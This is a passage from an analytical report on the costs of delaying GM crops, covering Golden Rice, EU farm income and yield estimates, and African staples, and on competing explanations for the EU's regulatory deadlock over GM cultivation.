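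Wesseler, who also co-wrote the studies of EU approval times and votes, built on this work with Zilberman. They started with India's burden of about 2.3 million DALYs a year, including about 71,600 child deaths, and used the low scenario, in which the rice prevents about 204,000 DALYs a year. Comparing a launch in 2002 with one in 2012, they calculated that the ten-year delay led to 2.04 million more DALYs, or 1.425 million after discounting later years at 3%.

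Wesseler and Zilberman describe the 1.4 million as life years lost "over the past decade", which is misleading. They compared two complete futures, and because farmers would have adopted the seed gradually, a good part of the loss would have come after 2012. Many of the lost years also reflect blindness and illness rather than death. If the rice reduced deaths by the same proportion as the total disease burden, it would prevent about 6,300 child deaths per year in the low scenario.

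The size of the loss depends mainly on how many people eat the rice and how much it helps them. If a quarter of those at risk ate it and it prevented 35% of their harm, it would remove 25% × 35%, or about 9%, of the burden, which is close to the low scenario. The loss is that share multiplied by 2.3 million DALYs a year and by the years of delay. The table uses a range of illustrative shares.

| Share of people at risk who eat the rice | Share of their harm prevented | Burden removed | Loss from a 10-year delay (DALYs) | Loss from a 5-year delay (DALYs) |
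|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.5% | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
| 25% | 35% | 8.75% | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 50% | 35% | 17.5% | 4.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 13.8 million | 6.9 million |

The last row is close to the optimistic scenario implied by Wesseler and Zilberman's figures, in which the benefits are nearly seven times as large as in the low one. Uptake is hard to predict. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 333 Filipino adults, the strongest influences on whether people intended to eat the rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. A permit does not guarantee that people will have either.

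Regulation also caused less than ten years of delay if the rice could not have been ready in 2002. If lighter rules would have allowed a launch in 2007, the loss from waiting until 2012 is half the published figure. If breeders would not have had a good variety before 2012 under any rules, regulation caused no loss in that decade. The estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of what Golden Rice might be worth to India, but a poor one of the harm that regulation did.

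Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much harm a government would have to fear to justify waiting. They valued each DALY at $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion after costs. They assumed the government expected to learn in about ten years whether its fears were founded, with a 50% chance that they were not. Under these assumptions, waiting makes sense only if the feared harm exceeds 61% of the rice's value, or $1.7 billion, equivalent to $199 million a year over a decade. They call this sum an indicator of the "economic power" of the opposition. But the calculation assumes that India had a finished crop to approve, and in 2016 they wrote that the country was not considering the rice, which they blamed on heavy domestic opposition.

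### The Cartagena Protocol and other links to Europe

The Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, is the most direct link between Europe and the Philippine case. It requires exporters to get a country's consent before first sending it a living GMO for planting. The country must base its decision on a risk assessment and may refuse if the science is uncertain. The EU pushed for this precautionary wording against opposition from exporting countries such as the United States and Canada.

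The Philippines built its biosafety rules on the Protocol. A 2006 executive order requires public participation at every stage of a decision on GMOs, in line with the Protocol. In 2015 the Supreme Court faulted the older rules partly because they had no mechanism for complying with international biosafety agreements. The Protocol therefore gave campaigners some of their legal arguments, but it did not require the outcome. The Philippines has approved 225 GM events under rules of this kind, and Brazil, which also joined the Protocol, is one of the world's largest growers of GM crops.

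Fear of losing European customers probably mattered little in the Philippines, which imports rice, or in Bangladesh, which eats nearly all the rice it grows. That fear is a more plausible cause of delay in India, a major exporter, because the EU has zero tolerance for unapproved GM rice in food. Even so, Wesseler and Zilberman blame Indian opponents rather than trade.

An EU research programme helped pay for the original work on the rice, while Greenpeace, which opposes the rice, has its headquarters in Amsterdam and many European donors. The petitioners in Manila also included Filipino farmers' groups, women's advocates and individual citizens, so the lawsuit was not simply a European campaign.

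Europe's example may have made precaution more respectable, but the Philippine court went further than EU law does. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2017 Fidenato ruling, an EU government would lose in court if it imposed an emergency ban on an approved crop for lack of "full scientific certainty".

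## Estimates of yields, income and health benefits forgone

As with Golden Rice, any estimate of what Europe has lost by restricting GM crops depends on when the crops would have been ready and how many people would have used them. Economists have put EU farmers' lost income at up to €929 million a year, and the worldwide cost of bans on growing GM crops at $69 billion in 2019 alone. There is strong evidence that these crops help the farmers who plant them, though in Europe the gain would probably come more from cheaper weed and insect control than from bigger harvests. The largest losses are in poor countries, and Europe is only partly responsible for them.

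### From one hectare to a whole country

EFSA assesses a crop's risks but not its benefits, and critics cited by Smart and colleagues object to this. Economists therefore have to estimate the losses from delay separately. They multiply the gain per hectare by the area farmers would probably have planted in each year of the delay, then subtract any extra costs, such as planting buffer rows between GM maize and a neighbour's field. They usually assume that farmers adopt a new seed gradually, and they discount gains in later years.

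The gain per hectare often shrinks as the planted area grows. *EU Losing Out on Contributions to Sustainable Farming from Biotech Crops* (2009), published by ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, reports that Europeans who grew insect-resistant maize in 2007 earned an average of €186 more per hectare, or €20.6 million more in total. It puts the potential gain on 4 million hectares at €247 million, or about €62 per hectare. The average is presumably lower because the first farmers to adopt were those with the worst corn borer problems. Multiplying their gain by the whole area would give €744 million, overstating the loss threefold.

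ISAAA's *15.4 Million Farmers Can't Be Wrong* (2011) cites smaller gains found by the Commission's Joint Research Centre: up to €122 more income per hectare, yields 11.8% higher under heavy insect attack, and insecticide savings of up to €20.40 per hectare. These are essentially Spanish results, because nearly all the EU's GM maize grew in Spain. The centre's highest income figure is well below ISAAA's average for 2007, though the two may cover different seasons.

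### What farmers gain

Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, pooled 147 studies from around the world to compare GM soybeans, maize and cotton with conventional crops. Their profit figures account for the higher price of GM seed.

| Average difference from conventional crops | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
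| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Cost of pesticide | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

Genetically modified crops yield more because they lose less to pests and weeds, not because they can produce more under perfect conditions. Farmers save money on herbicide-tolerant crops without using less herbicide, because the herbicides they use on them are often cheaper.

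These averages are a poor guide to Europe. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains were 60 points higher. Small farmers in the tropics lose more of their harvest to pests, and seed companies often have no patent there, so they cannot charge as much for the seed.

Selection bias may also inflate the results. If more skilled farmers buy GM seed first, some of the yield gain measured in farm surveys will come from their skill rather than the seed. Klümper and Qaim found yield gains about 7 percentage points lower in field trials, where researchers choose what goes on each plot, than in farm surveys. They attribute the gap to pests doing more damage on ordinary farms than on well-managed plots. That is plausible, but selection bias would produce the same pattern. There is some evidence against selection bias, because studies that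 adjusted statistically for differences in farming methods found larger gains. However, they could adjust only for recorded differences.

### National harvests

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a large review by the US National Academies, found that GM crops had reduced insect damage and insecticide use, saved farmers time and raised their margins, according to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, an article on African biosafety rules. But the review found no "significant signature" of genetic engineering in the growth of national US yields of maize, cotton or soybeans. These findings are compatible because, where farmers already control insects and weeds well, a GM trait can replace sprays and labour without raising yields much.

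*National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) estimates how GM varieties affected yields across 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. It measures how the yields of cotton, maize, rapeseed and soybeans changed relative to other crops in the same country after farmers began growing GM varieties, and compares that with the change in countries that had not allowed them. This removes the effect of anything that helps all of a country's crops at once, such as good weather or economic growth, and of worldwide trends in any one crop.

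Yields were about 40% higher on average ten years after approval. In a country as poor and warm as India, the two economists estimate that GM maize could raise national yields by 64%. In a country like the United States, only cotton showed a detectable gain. American farmers still plant GM maize and soybeans because the seed makes pest and weed control cheaper.

The 40% estimate looks high, since it is nearly twice the average in the farm studies even though it includes fields where farmers kept conventional seed. Hansen and Wingender's method cannot separate the effect of the GM trait from that of other improvements made to the same crop in the same country at the same time, such as better conventional breeding. However, these crops' yields showed no sign of pulling ahead before approval, which strengthens the method.

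The journalist Danny Hakim argued that Europe had not lost large harvests by forgoing GM crops, pointing out that yields in the United States and Europe had followed similar trends although only American farmers had switched. *‘Little doubt’ GMOs increase crop yields* (2018), a reply reposted on the pro-GM site Genetic Literacy Project, says that GM seed improves pest control and lets farmers plant more densely. The two trends cannot show what European yields would have been with GM seed, because the regions differ in pests, climate and subsidies. But Hansen and Wingender used a better comparison and also found no clear effect on maize in countries like the United States. Hakim is therefore probably right about large harvests, though European farmers may still have lost something.

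Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to world farm output in 2019 and that bans on growing them cost a further $69 billion. The first figure is the estimated gain in countries that grow the crops. The second is the projected gain in countries that do not, had they all lifted their bans ten years earlier. The same projection implies that the world would have harvested 28% more maize. An increase that large would lower the price, so farmers would gain less than the estimate suggests and buyers would gain more.

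The newest and largest estimate of farm income gains comes from Brookes (2026), who calculates in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* that GM crops have raised farmers' incomes by $384.9 billion since 1996, or $106 per hectare, with 68% of this coming from higher yields and production. Brookes, who works for the consultancy PG Economics, builds the total from estimates of farm-level effects, so any selection bias in those estimates would carry into the total. Han (2026), in *GM Crops and Trade Policies*, uses a model of world trade to examine how bans on growing and importing GM crops affect welfare and spending.

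### Estimates for European farmers

Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, produced the broadest estimate. They assumed that EU farmers would grow GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever they needed them, and calculated a gain of €443–929 million a year, mostly from lower costs rather than higher yields. Spread over the EU's 102 million hectares of arable land, this is €4–9 per hectare.

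*Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens) estimates the loss for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet alone at €169 million a year, about €199 per hectare on some 850,000 hectares. *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) estimates the loss for insect-resistant maize in France at €62 million a year.

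| Crop | Estimated yearly loss | What researchers observed | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant maize, EU (ISAAA) | €160–247 million | Income of growers in 2007 | Farmers would plant 2.25–4 million hectares |
| Insect-resistant maize, France (Wesseler and colleagues) | €62 million | Yields and costs in a French field trial | 30% of the maize area, reached at half the American speed |
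| Five crops, EU (Park and colleagues) | €443–929 million | Success of the crops in other countries | They would also pay in Europe wherever farmers needed them |

The French figure is based on few trial plots. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) used data from the same trial project in an earlier paper, *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve*, and explain that the GM results come from three plots because protesters had destroyed a fourth plot. The €62 million also includes the effect of EU farm subsidies. Without them the gain is €36 million, which is closer to what France as a whole would gain, since taxpayers fund the difference.

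Wesseler and colleagues claim that Spain gained about €135 million in roughly its first five years of growing the maize, while France gave up €310 million by not growing it. The French figure is five times the annual average, but in their own model farmers adopt slowly, so the gain in the first five years would have been far below average. The Spanish figure averages €27 million a year, more than the €20.6 million that ISAAA reported for all EU growers combined in 2007.

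None of these figures covers crops that companies never developed because they did not expect to get a permit. Julian Little of Bayer CropScience told the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the EU's share of world spending on agricultural research had fallen from a third to less than a tenth in twenty years. Bayer has an interest in the matter, and the share could have fallen for many reasons, including growth in other regions.

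### Greenhouse gases

In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim describe their 2022 estimate that if the EU had grown GM crops as widely as the United States does, it would have avoided emissions of 33 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's farm emissions in 2017. Almost all of the savings come from land use, because larger harvests in Europe would mean that farmers elsewhere needed to clear less forest and grassland.

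The study assumes that insect resistance raises yields by 9.7% and herbicide tolerance by 6.5%, and that each extra tonne grown in Europe would replace a tonne grown elsewhere. It acknowledges that assuming one-for-one replacement probably overstates the benefit, but considers this more than offset by its assumption that other countries would not follow Europe in adopting the crops.

The yield gains are a bigger source of doubt. Maize and oilseed rape account for 30 of the 33 million tonnes, and Hansen and Wingender found no statistically significant gain for either crop in countries like the United States. Their central estimate for maize was a gain of about 8% after eleven years, but the margin of error easily includes both zero and the 9.7% that Kovak and colleagues used. The national data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the saving.

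Brookes (2022), in *Genetically Modified (GM) Crop Use 1996–2020*, estimates that GM crops worldwide saved 23.6 million tonnes of CO2 in 2020 through lower fuel use and less ploughing. The proposed European saving is larger only because it includes avoided land clearance, which nobody can observe directly. Hansen and Wingender found that cropland expanded after governments approved GM soybeans, but that the earlier trend could explain the expansion.

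Recent reviews are cautious. In *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change mitigation*, Smyth, Phillips and Castle (2024) conclude that GM crops help to limit climate change but describe the evidence as "still evolving". In *Environmental impacts of genetically modified crops*, Noack, Engist and colleagues (2024), including Qaim, find mixed effects on biodiversity, deforestation and human health, depending on the trait and the scale.

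### Delayed crops in Africa

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) estimates the cost of delay for three staple crops. The estimate combines farmers' and consumers' gains with the value of reducing stunting, in which malnutrition leaves children too short for their age. The paper assumes that farmers would eventually plant the new seed on 40% of the area, after 20 years, and values each case of stunting at $1,000. The ranges in the table reflect two ways of estimating how much extra food reduces stunting.

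| Crop | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-resistant banana, Uganda | $57–97 million | $479–819 million |
| Insect-resistant maize, Kenya | $22–50 million | $184–419 million |
| Insect-resistant cowpea, Nigeria | $33–47 million | $279–392 million |
| Insect-resistant cowpea, Niger | $15 million | $124–126 million |
| Insect-resistant cowpea, Benin | $2 million | $17–20 million |

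The researchers also estimated the lives lost to delay. A one-year delay to the cowpea would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths in Nigeria. Kenya could have saved 440–4,000 lives by adopting the maize in 2006, and Uganda 500–5,500 by adopting the banana in 2007. The upper figures are up to thirty times the lower ones because the results depend heavily on how many farmers adopt the seed and how the researchers convert extra calories into lives saved. These figures come from a model rather than a count of deaths, but it is reasonable to expect that more food in places with widespread hunger would save some lives.

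The starting dates are the weakest part of these estimates, as they were for Golden Rice. For Kenya, the researchers used the date by which the maize project had hoped to reach farmers. For Uganda, they used 2007, when field trials of the banana began, although no crop reaches farmers in the year its field trials begin. They asked several experts what had happened to one of the two disease-resistant bananas but could not find out.

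Europe's part in these delays varies by crop. Hansen and Wingender write that many African governments ban GM crops out of concern for their exports to Europe. They cite Mexico, which authorised GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew approval at once because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU. Such fears matter less for Uganda's cooking banana, a staple that Ugandans eat themselves, and the obstacle there was legal. In 2000 Uganda refused field trials of GM cotton and maize partly because it had no biosafety policy. Many African governments read the Cartagena Protocol, which Europe championed, as requiring a biosafety law before any approval, although the treaty allows exceptions.

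### When waiting is worth the cost

If a crop might do permanent damage, a government may be right to delay approval until it knows more, even if the delay means forgoing benefits. Economists use real options theory, borrowed from finance, to work out when waiting is better.

Demont and colleagues illustrate the value of waiting with a sugar-beet farmer. To grow GM beet, the farmer must buy a new planting machine at a net cost of €1,600 and cannot resell it. The GM beet will bring in either €300 or €100 more per year, with equal probability, and the farmer will know which after one year. With a 10% discount rate, the average of €200 a year is worth €2,000, so buying now yields an expected profit of €400. A farmer who waits a year can choose to buy only if the gain turns out to be €300. That profit is worth €1,273 today and has a 50% chance of occurring, so the expected profit from waiting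 is €636. Waiting is worth €236 more, even though the farmer gives up the first year's income. If the farmer could resell the machine at full price, there would be no reason to wait.

Wesseler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole country. Some effects of a crop stop when farmers stop planting it, such as extra income. Others persist, such as genes that have spread to wild plants, or the harm avoided by spraying less. The government should release the crop only if the permanent costs stay below a ceiling, I*:

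I* = R + W ÷ h

W is the yearly benefit that stops if farmers stop planting the crop, and R is the yearly value of permanent benefits, mainly from using less pesticide and fuel. The hurdle rate, h, is always greater than 1 and measures how much waiting is worth. Scatasta and colleagues give its formula:

h = β ÷ (β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, δ is the return investors require minus the expected growth in benefits, and σ² measures how much the benefits fluctuate. Larger fluctuations raise the hurdle and lower the ceiling.

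For insect-resistant maize in France, W is €62 million and R is €0.24 million. The published ceiling implies a hurdle rate of about 1.15. Dividing W by 1.15 and adding R gives roughly €54 million, so France should have allowed the maize if its permanent harm was worth less than about €54 million a year. Without an allowance for the value of waiting, the ceiling would have been just over €62 million.

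A country with a larger benefit can have a lower ceiling if its hurdle is higher. Demont and colleagues estimate the benefit of herbicide-tolerant sugar beet at €251 per hectare in Finland and €179 in France. The hurdle is 3.69 in Finland and 1.25 in France, so the ceiling is €69 per hectare in Finland and €145 in France.

The economists drew opposite conclusions from such ceilings. Demont and colleagues noted that the EU-wide ceiling for sugar beet was 76 times the environmental benefit of spraying less, and doubted that the crop could do that much more harm than the sprays it replaced. But the ceiling for maize is less than €1 per person per year. If people would pay more than that to avoid GM maize, banning it is the better choice, and Scatasta and colleagues called this a strong argument against releasing it immediately.

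The evidence that people would pay is weak. Wesseler and colleagues rely on a survey about GM vegetable oil and salmon, and people often tell researchers they would pay more than they actually pay in a shop. The comparison with pesticides is also inconclusive, because people who want to wait worry about kinds of damage that pesticides do not cause.

The model's hurdle rate is based on past swings in farm revenues, so it reflects uncertainty about maize prices and harvests, not about effects on insects or wild plants. Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. Wesseler and colleagues thought the EU was wise to wait until it had labelling and tracing rules to protect people who wanted to avoid GM food. Those rules have applied since 2004, so this argument does not support later delays.

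In the African study, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues found that the rule can make delay too easy to defend. Under their assumptions, a government can justify waiting if it fears costs worth only about two-thirds of a crop's benefits. Opponents can therefore win a postponement by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, without having to show that harm is likely.

### Resistance, industry money and unwilling buyers

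Most forecasts multiply a gain measured early on by many years, but the gain can shrink as insects and weeds adapt. Klümper and Qaim acknowledge that herbicide-tolerant crops have increased the use of broad-spectrum weedkillers in some places. If corn borers became resistant to Bt, organic farmers, who spray it as a natural insecticide, would also lose it. Demont and colleagues add that even if insects become vulnerable again once farmers stop using Bt, the income lost in the meantime does not come back. The best evidence that GM crops remain worthwhile is that in countries that have grown them since the 1990s, adoption passed 90% after 20 years. This suggests that the seed still pays for most farmers there, but not that the gain per hectare has held up.

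Critics also distrust the source of the numbers. Klümper and Qaim found that industry-funded studies reported yield gains only 1.7 percentage points higher than others, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error was wide enough that the bias could exceed ten points, and they had too few industry-funded results to test for bias in profits. Studies in academic journals reported yield gains 12 points higher than studies published elsewhere. Klümper and Qaim attribute this gap to poor reports by campaign groups, while a sceptic would suspect that journals prefer positive findings. The data cannot show which explanation is right. Public money funded some of the most useful work, including Hansen and Wingender's study, which a Danish research council paid for. Its results for rich countries are less favourable to the industry than Brookes's.

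The gains also disappear if nobody will buy the crop. Scatasta and colleagues assumed that demand for maize would not fall, reasoning that people who avoid GM food already buy organic. That assumption is fairly safe for maize, because about 80% of it is fed to animals and their meat needs no GM label. It is much less safe for sugar, which shoppers buy directly and which would need a label. If supermarkets had refused GM sugar, refiners would have refused the beet, and much of the €169 million a year would not have reached farmers.

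Separation rules would reduce the gains further. Scatasta and colleagues calculated that farmers would not grow insect-resistant maize if following such rules cost more than about €78 per hectare. Small farms would reach that limit first, because buffer rows take up a larger share of a small field.

Better estimates of yield or income would probably not change many votes. *Public Concerns Farm Level Performance and the GM Crop Debate*, an article in *Choices*, points out that opponents mostly worry about health, the environment and whether they can trust regulators, and that farm results alone cannot answer those concerns.

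## Competing explanations of the deadlock

If better evidence on harvests and incomes would change few votes, something else must keep EU governments from deciding on GM crops. Researchers have blamed consumers' fears, campaigners, farmers, pesticide makers, the voting rules, a European preference for precaution, and the crops' lack of benefits for shoppers. Some see no failure, because governments disagree about values and the law allows them to. Any explanation has to account for why the EU imports GM feed that its own farmers are not allowed to grow, why governments vote much the same way whatever the crop, and why many long-standing opponents voted in 2026 to exempt gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

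### Public opinion after mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate beef. Officials had long told the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in Europe later that year. One explanation of the deadlock is that people who had just lost trust in food regulators did not trust them about GM food either, and governments followed their voters.

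The best evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) gives the share of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The governments of the first five countries in the table announced the 1999 halt in approvals.

| Support for GM food (%) | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
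| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | 26 | 16 | 19 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Between 1996 and 1999, support fell in 13 of the 15 countries then in the EU, and by ten points or more in seven of them. In Greece, opposition among people with an opinion rose from 51% to 79%. The governments that announced the halt were therefore mostly responding to a real change in opinion at home, although Danish opinion was already hostile and had not changed.

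BSE explains less of the fall in support for GM food than the timing suggests. Britain had by far the most cases, yet by 2010 its people were the most favourable to GM food in the EU. Support fell furthest in Greece, which had not reported a case by 1999. The 1996 survey also took place in the autumn, months after the BSE announcement, so the announcement alone does not explain the fall in support that followed.

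The scandal also cannot explain why opposition lasted. The social scientists who analysed the 2010 survey thought the crisis of confidence of the 1990s had largely passed, but they found only 27% support for GM food across the EU and no country with a majority in favour. Stricter rules did not win people over either. The five governments had demanded labelling and tracing laws partly to restore public confidence, and the EU adopted them in 2003, but support was lower in 2005 than in 2002 in 13 of the 15 countries.

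Public opinion helps to predict which governments vote yes. Smart and colleagues identify the governments that voted the same way in at least 80% of Standing Committee ballots between late 2003 and 2014. Comparing these governments' votes with the 2010 survey shows a fairly clear pattern.

| Usual vote | Support for GM food among people with an opinion, 2010 |
|---|---|
| For | United Kingdom 44%, Czech Republic 41%, Spain 35%, Finland 30%, Netherlands 30%, Estonia 28%, Sweden 28%, Romania 16% |
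| Against | Hungary 32%, Austria 23%, Luxembourg 19%, Lithuania 11%, Cyprus 10%, Greece 10% |

Support averages about 32% in the first group and 18% in the second, with Romania and Hungary as the exceptions. But all eight governments in the first group regularly voted for GM crops, even though most of their citizens who had an opinion did not want these crops encouraged. Public opinion seems to limit what a government will do but not determine it.

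People also care less about the subject than they did. EFSA's *Food safety* (2025) reports a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2025 in which people picked the food issues that concerned them most from a list of those they had heard of. A quarter chose GM ingredients, which came ninth of 15 topics, well behind pesticide residues at 39%, and 9% chose new techniques such as genome editing. Only 6% mentioned GMOs or biotechnology without a list. In Bulgaria, however, GM ingredients were the most common choice, at 43%.

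Six years earlier, ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019) concluded from a similar result that most Europeans were largely unconcerned about GM food. GMWatch's *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away* replied that people worry little because GM ingredients are largely absent from their food. GMWatch has a point, because these surveys measure what worries people most, not what they would accept. People who don't list GMOs among their main worries might still object if supermarkets started selling GM bread.

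Polls on specific laws are even harder to interpret. *Poll* (2025), from the campaign group Eko, reports that 82% of Danes wanted the EU to keep strict rules instead of loosening them for new techniques. But the statement they agreed with said that strict rules protect food safety, the environment and consumers' right to choose, and few people would object to that. The Danish government voted for the gene-editing law six months later.

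### Campaigners, supermarkets and green ministers

The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientists William Munro, Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins give campaigning groups a larger role. Activists had warned about genetic engineering since the 1980s, but most people had ignored them. After 1996 the public was nervous and activists had a specific product to campaign against, so they put pressure on supermarkets as well as ministers. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and other large European chains soon followed.

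Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, explain why retailers gave in to activists so easily. Retailers care about sales, so they may stop selling a GM product if activists protest outside their stores. They lose very little by doing so, because few customers come in looking for GM food.

Campaigners also had allies in government. In June 1999 Greens ran the environment ministries of France and Italy, which both signed the declaration announcing the halt. Greens also ran those of Germany and Finland, but these countries signed only a milder statement, while Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg signed the declaration without any Greens in office. Green ministers probably helped bring about the halt, but it did not depend on them. Green votes also mattered in other ways. Smart and colleagues mention a French bargain with ecologists that traded GM crops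 off against nuclear energy and had little to do with the merits of individual crops.

Anti-GM campaigns explain well why the EU accepts GM animal feed but not GM food or cultivation. Shoppers can refuse to buy food labelled as GM, and protesters can pull up the plants in a field trial. Meat from animals raised on GM soya carries no label, so shoppers cannot boycott it without giving up conventional meat.

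Campaigners are a weaker explanation of national differences. Britain had some of the most effective campaigns, and its shops cleared GM food from their shelves, but its government kept voting for GM crops. Environmental groups also fought the gene-editing law and lost, even though they still had most of the arguments and many of the allies they had in 1999. Campaigners seem to have been strongest when the public was already turning against the product and governments had nothing to lose by agreeing with them.

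### Farmers and pesticide makers

Economists tend to look for whoever profits from a policy. Wesseler observes that views on GM crops often depend on who gains and who loses, and that insect-resistant crops benefit the owners of the new seed and hurt insecticide makers. Zilberman and colleagues apply this to the United States and Europe. Around 2000, farm chemical sales were down about 10% as farmers spent the money on GM seed with built-in pest control. The seed companies were mostly American, and many of the chemical companies losing sales were European. The American government therefore had reason to promote its seed exports, while European governments had reason to protect their chemical exporters.

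Smart and colleagues' voting data can be used to test this explanation. If governments were protecting European companies, they would have been more likely to support European applicants, who accounted for over a third of the votes in the sample. The applicant's home region made no significant difference. If governments were protecting insecticide sales, they would have resisted insect-resistant crops more than herbicide-tolerant ones, which farmers grow so that they can spray them with herbicide. The study found no robust difference between the two types of crop.

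The theory also does not easily explain later events. BASF, Bayer and Syngenta all developed GM crops, and in 2018 Bayer bought Monsanto, so a German company now owns MON810. European industry has for years had good reason to want approvals, but governments still cannot agree on them.

Another version of the theory holds that European farmers lobby for rules that keep GM crops out because American and Brazilian growers can make better use of the technology. But a rule that forbids Europeans to grow GM crops while admitting American imports would do little to protect them. *On Butterflies and Frankenstein* (Swinnen and Vandemoortele, 2011) adds that EU farmers were at first less opposed to the technology than this theory implies, and that European and American rules initially moved in the same direction.

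Economic interest does much better at explaining why imports continue, since livestock farmers depend on GM soya. The approvals follow the organised interests of feed buyers, though the theory usually concentrates on pesticide sellers.

### How a temporary scare could produce a lasting ban

Swinnen and Vandemoortele think that neither consumers nor producers can explain the difference between Europe and America alone, so they combine them in a mathematical model. Two identical countries each decide whether to allow a cheap new technology or to permit only the conventional one. The government weighs the welfare of the whole country against contributions from producers, who are the only organised lobby. The cost of producing one unit is

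c = b·s² + a·(s − s₋₁)²

Here s is the current standard, which is higher where the government allows only conventional production, and s₋₁ is the standard in the previous period. The first term makes conventional production more expensive. The second is a temporary cost of changing methods.

Suppose conventional maize costs 10 per unit, GM maize costs 6, and switching in either direction adds 2 in the first period. A food scare leads country A to ban GM maize while country B allows it. Then the scare passes. If A lifts the ban, its farmers switch and pay 8, while B's farmers, who have already switched, pay 6. If A keeps the ban, its farmers pay 10, while B's farmers would have to switch back and pay 12 to sell there. A's farmers can undercut their rivals only under the ban, so they lobby to keep it. If the government gives their interests enough weight, the ban survives even though consumers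 have stopped caring.

The model elegantly shows that a brief difference in mood could cause a long-lasting difference in law. But its mechanism depends on the ban covering imports as well as home production, and in the EU it mostly does not. A French maize grower is not protected from competition with American GM maize that the EU has approved as feed. The main European farm lobby also supported the gene-editing law, which the model's farmers would presumably have opposed. The idea of lock-in is useful, but its main cause is probably something other than farmers' self-interest.

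The decision procedure is the better candidate. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, who study the transatlantic dispute, emphasise that the EU has many levels of government and many points at which someone can block a decision. The United States has no committee of state governments that votes on each new GM maize. Burns (2012) describes EU biotechnology policy as locked into a "sub-optimal path", with a fractured regulatory system and few new crops on the market.

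The rules can't fully explain the deadlock, since the same committees agree on almost everything else. But they do determine what happens when governments disagree. Changing them requires a majority among the same governments that cannot agree on the crops, and the reforms proposed in 2015 and 2017 both failed. The rules also mean that voting against imports has almost no consequences, so ministers have little reason to examine the particular crop under consideration. This may be why votes depend much more on the country than on the crop.

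The gene-editing law shows that lock-in is not absolute, but governments took eight years after the court ruling to pass it, and it left the procedure for transgenic crops unchanged.

### Is Europe just more cautious?

The cultural explanation is that Europeans dislike risk, or like nature, more than Americans do. In *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, the political scientist Grace Skogstad (2011) describes distinct approaches to GMO risk on either side of the Atlantic. The laws clearly differ, but this may not reflect a difference in temperament.

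David Vogel, an American political scientist quoted by Swinnen and Vandemoortele, found that American consumer and environmental protection rules tended to be stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. From around 1990, many important European rules became the more precautionary. Deep-rooted cultural attitudes should not reverse in a few years. Swinnen and Vandemoortele also cite research suggesting that American consumers do not much like GM food either.

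Culture explains the differences within Europe no better. Spain has grown GM maize since the 1990s and Austria has tried to ban it for about as long, though both have been bound by the same precautionary treaty throughout. If precaution were the real motive, governments should also have balked at letting many gene-edited plants onto the market without a safety assessment, as Austria did, but eighteen of them did not.

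A narrower claim holds up better, though it is an argument about institutions. Once the EU had written precaution into its laws, officials and judges had to apply it whatever the public mood, as in the Court of Justice's reasoning in 2018.

Europeans do seem to object to GM food as unnatural. In the 2010 survey, 76% of people with an opinion thought it was unnatural, and cloned animals, which raise the same worry more strongly, had only 18% support. This objection might be a cultural trait, but the survey has no American figures for comparison.

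### Medicines, apples and the missing benefit

Europeans have accepted genetic engineering in medicine for decades. Human insulin made by GM bacteria went on sale in 1982 (Moschini 2008), and Zilberman and colleagues cite an estimate that 40–45% of new drugs involve some genetic modification. A diabetic can see the benefit of insulin, but a shopper sees none in a herbicide-tolerant soybean because its advantages go mainly to the farmer and the seed company.

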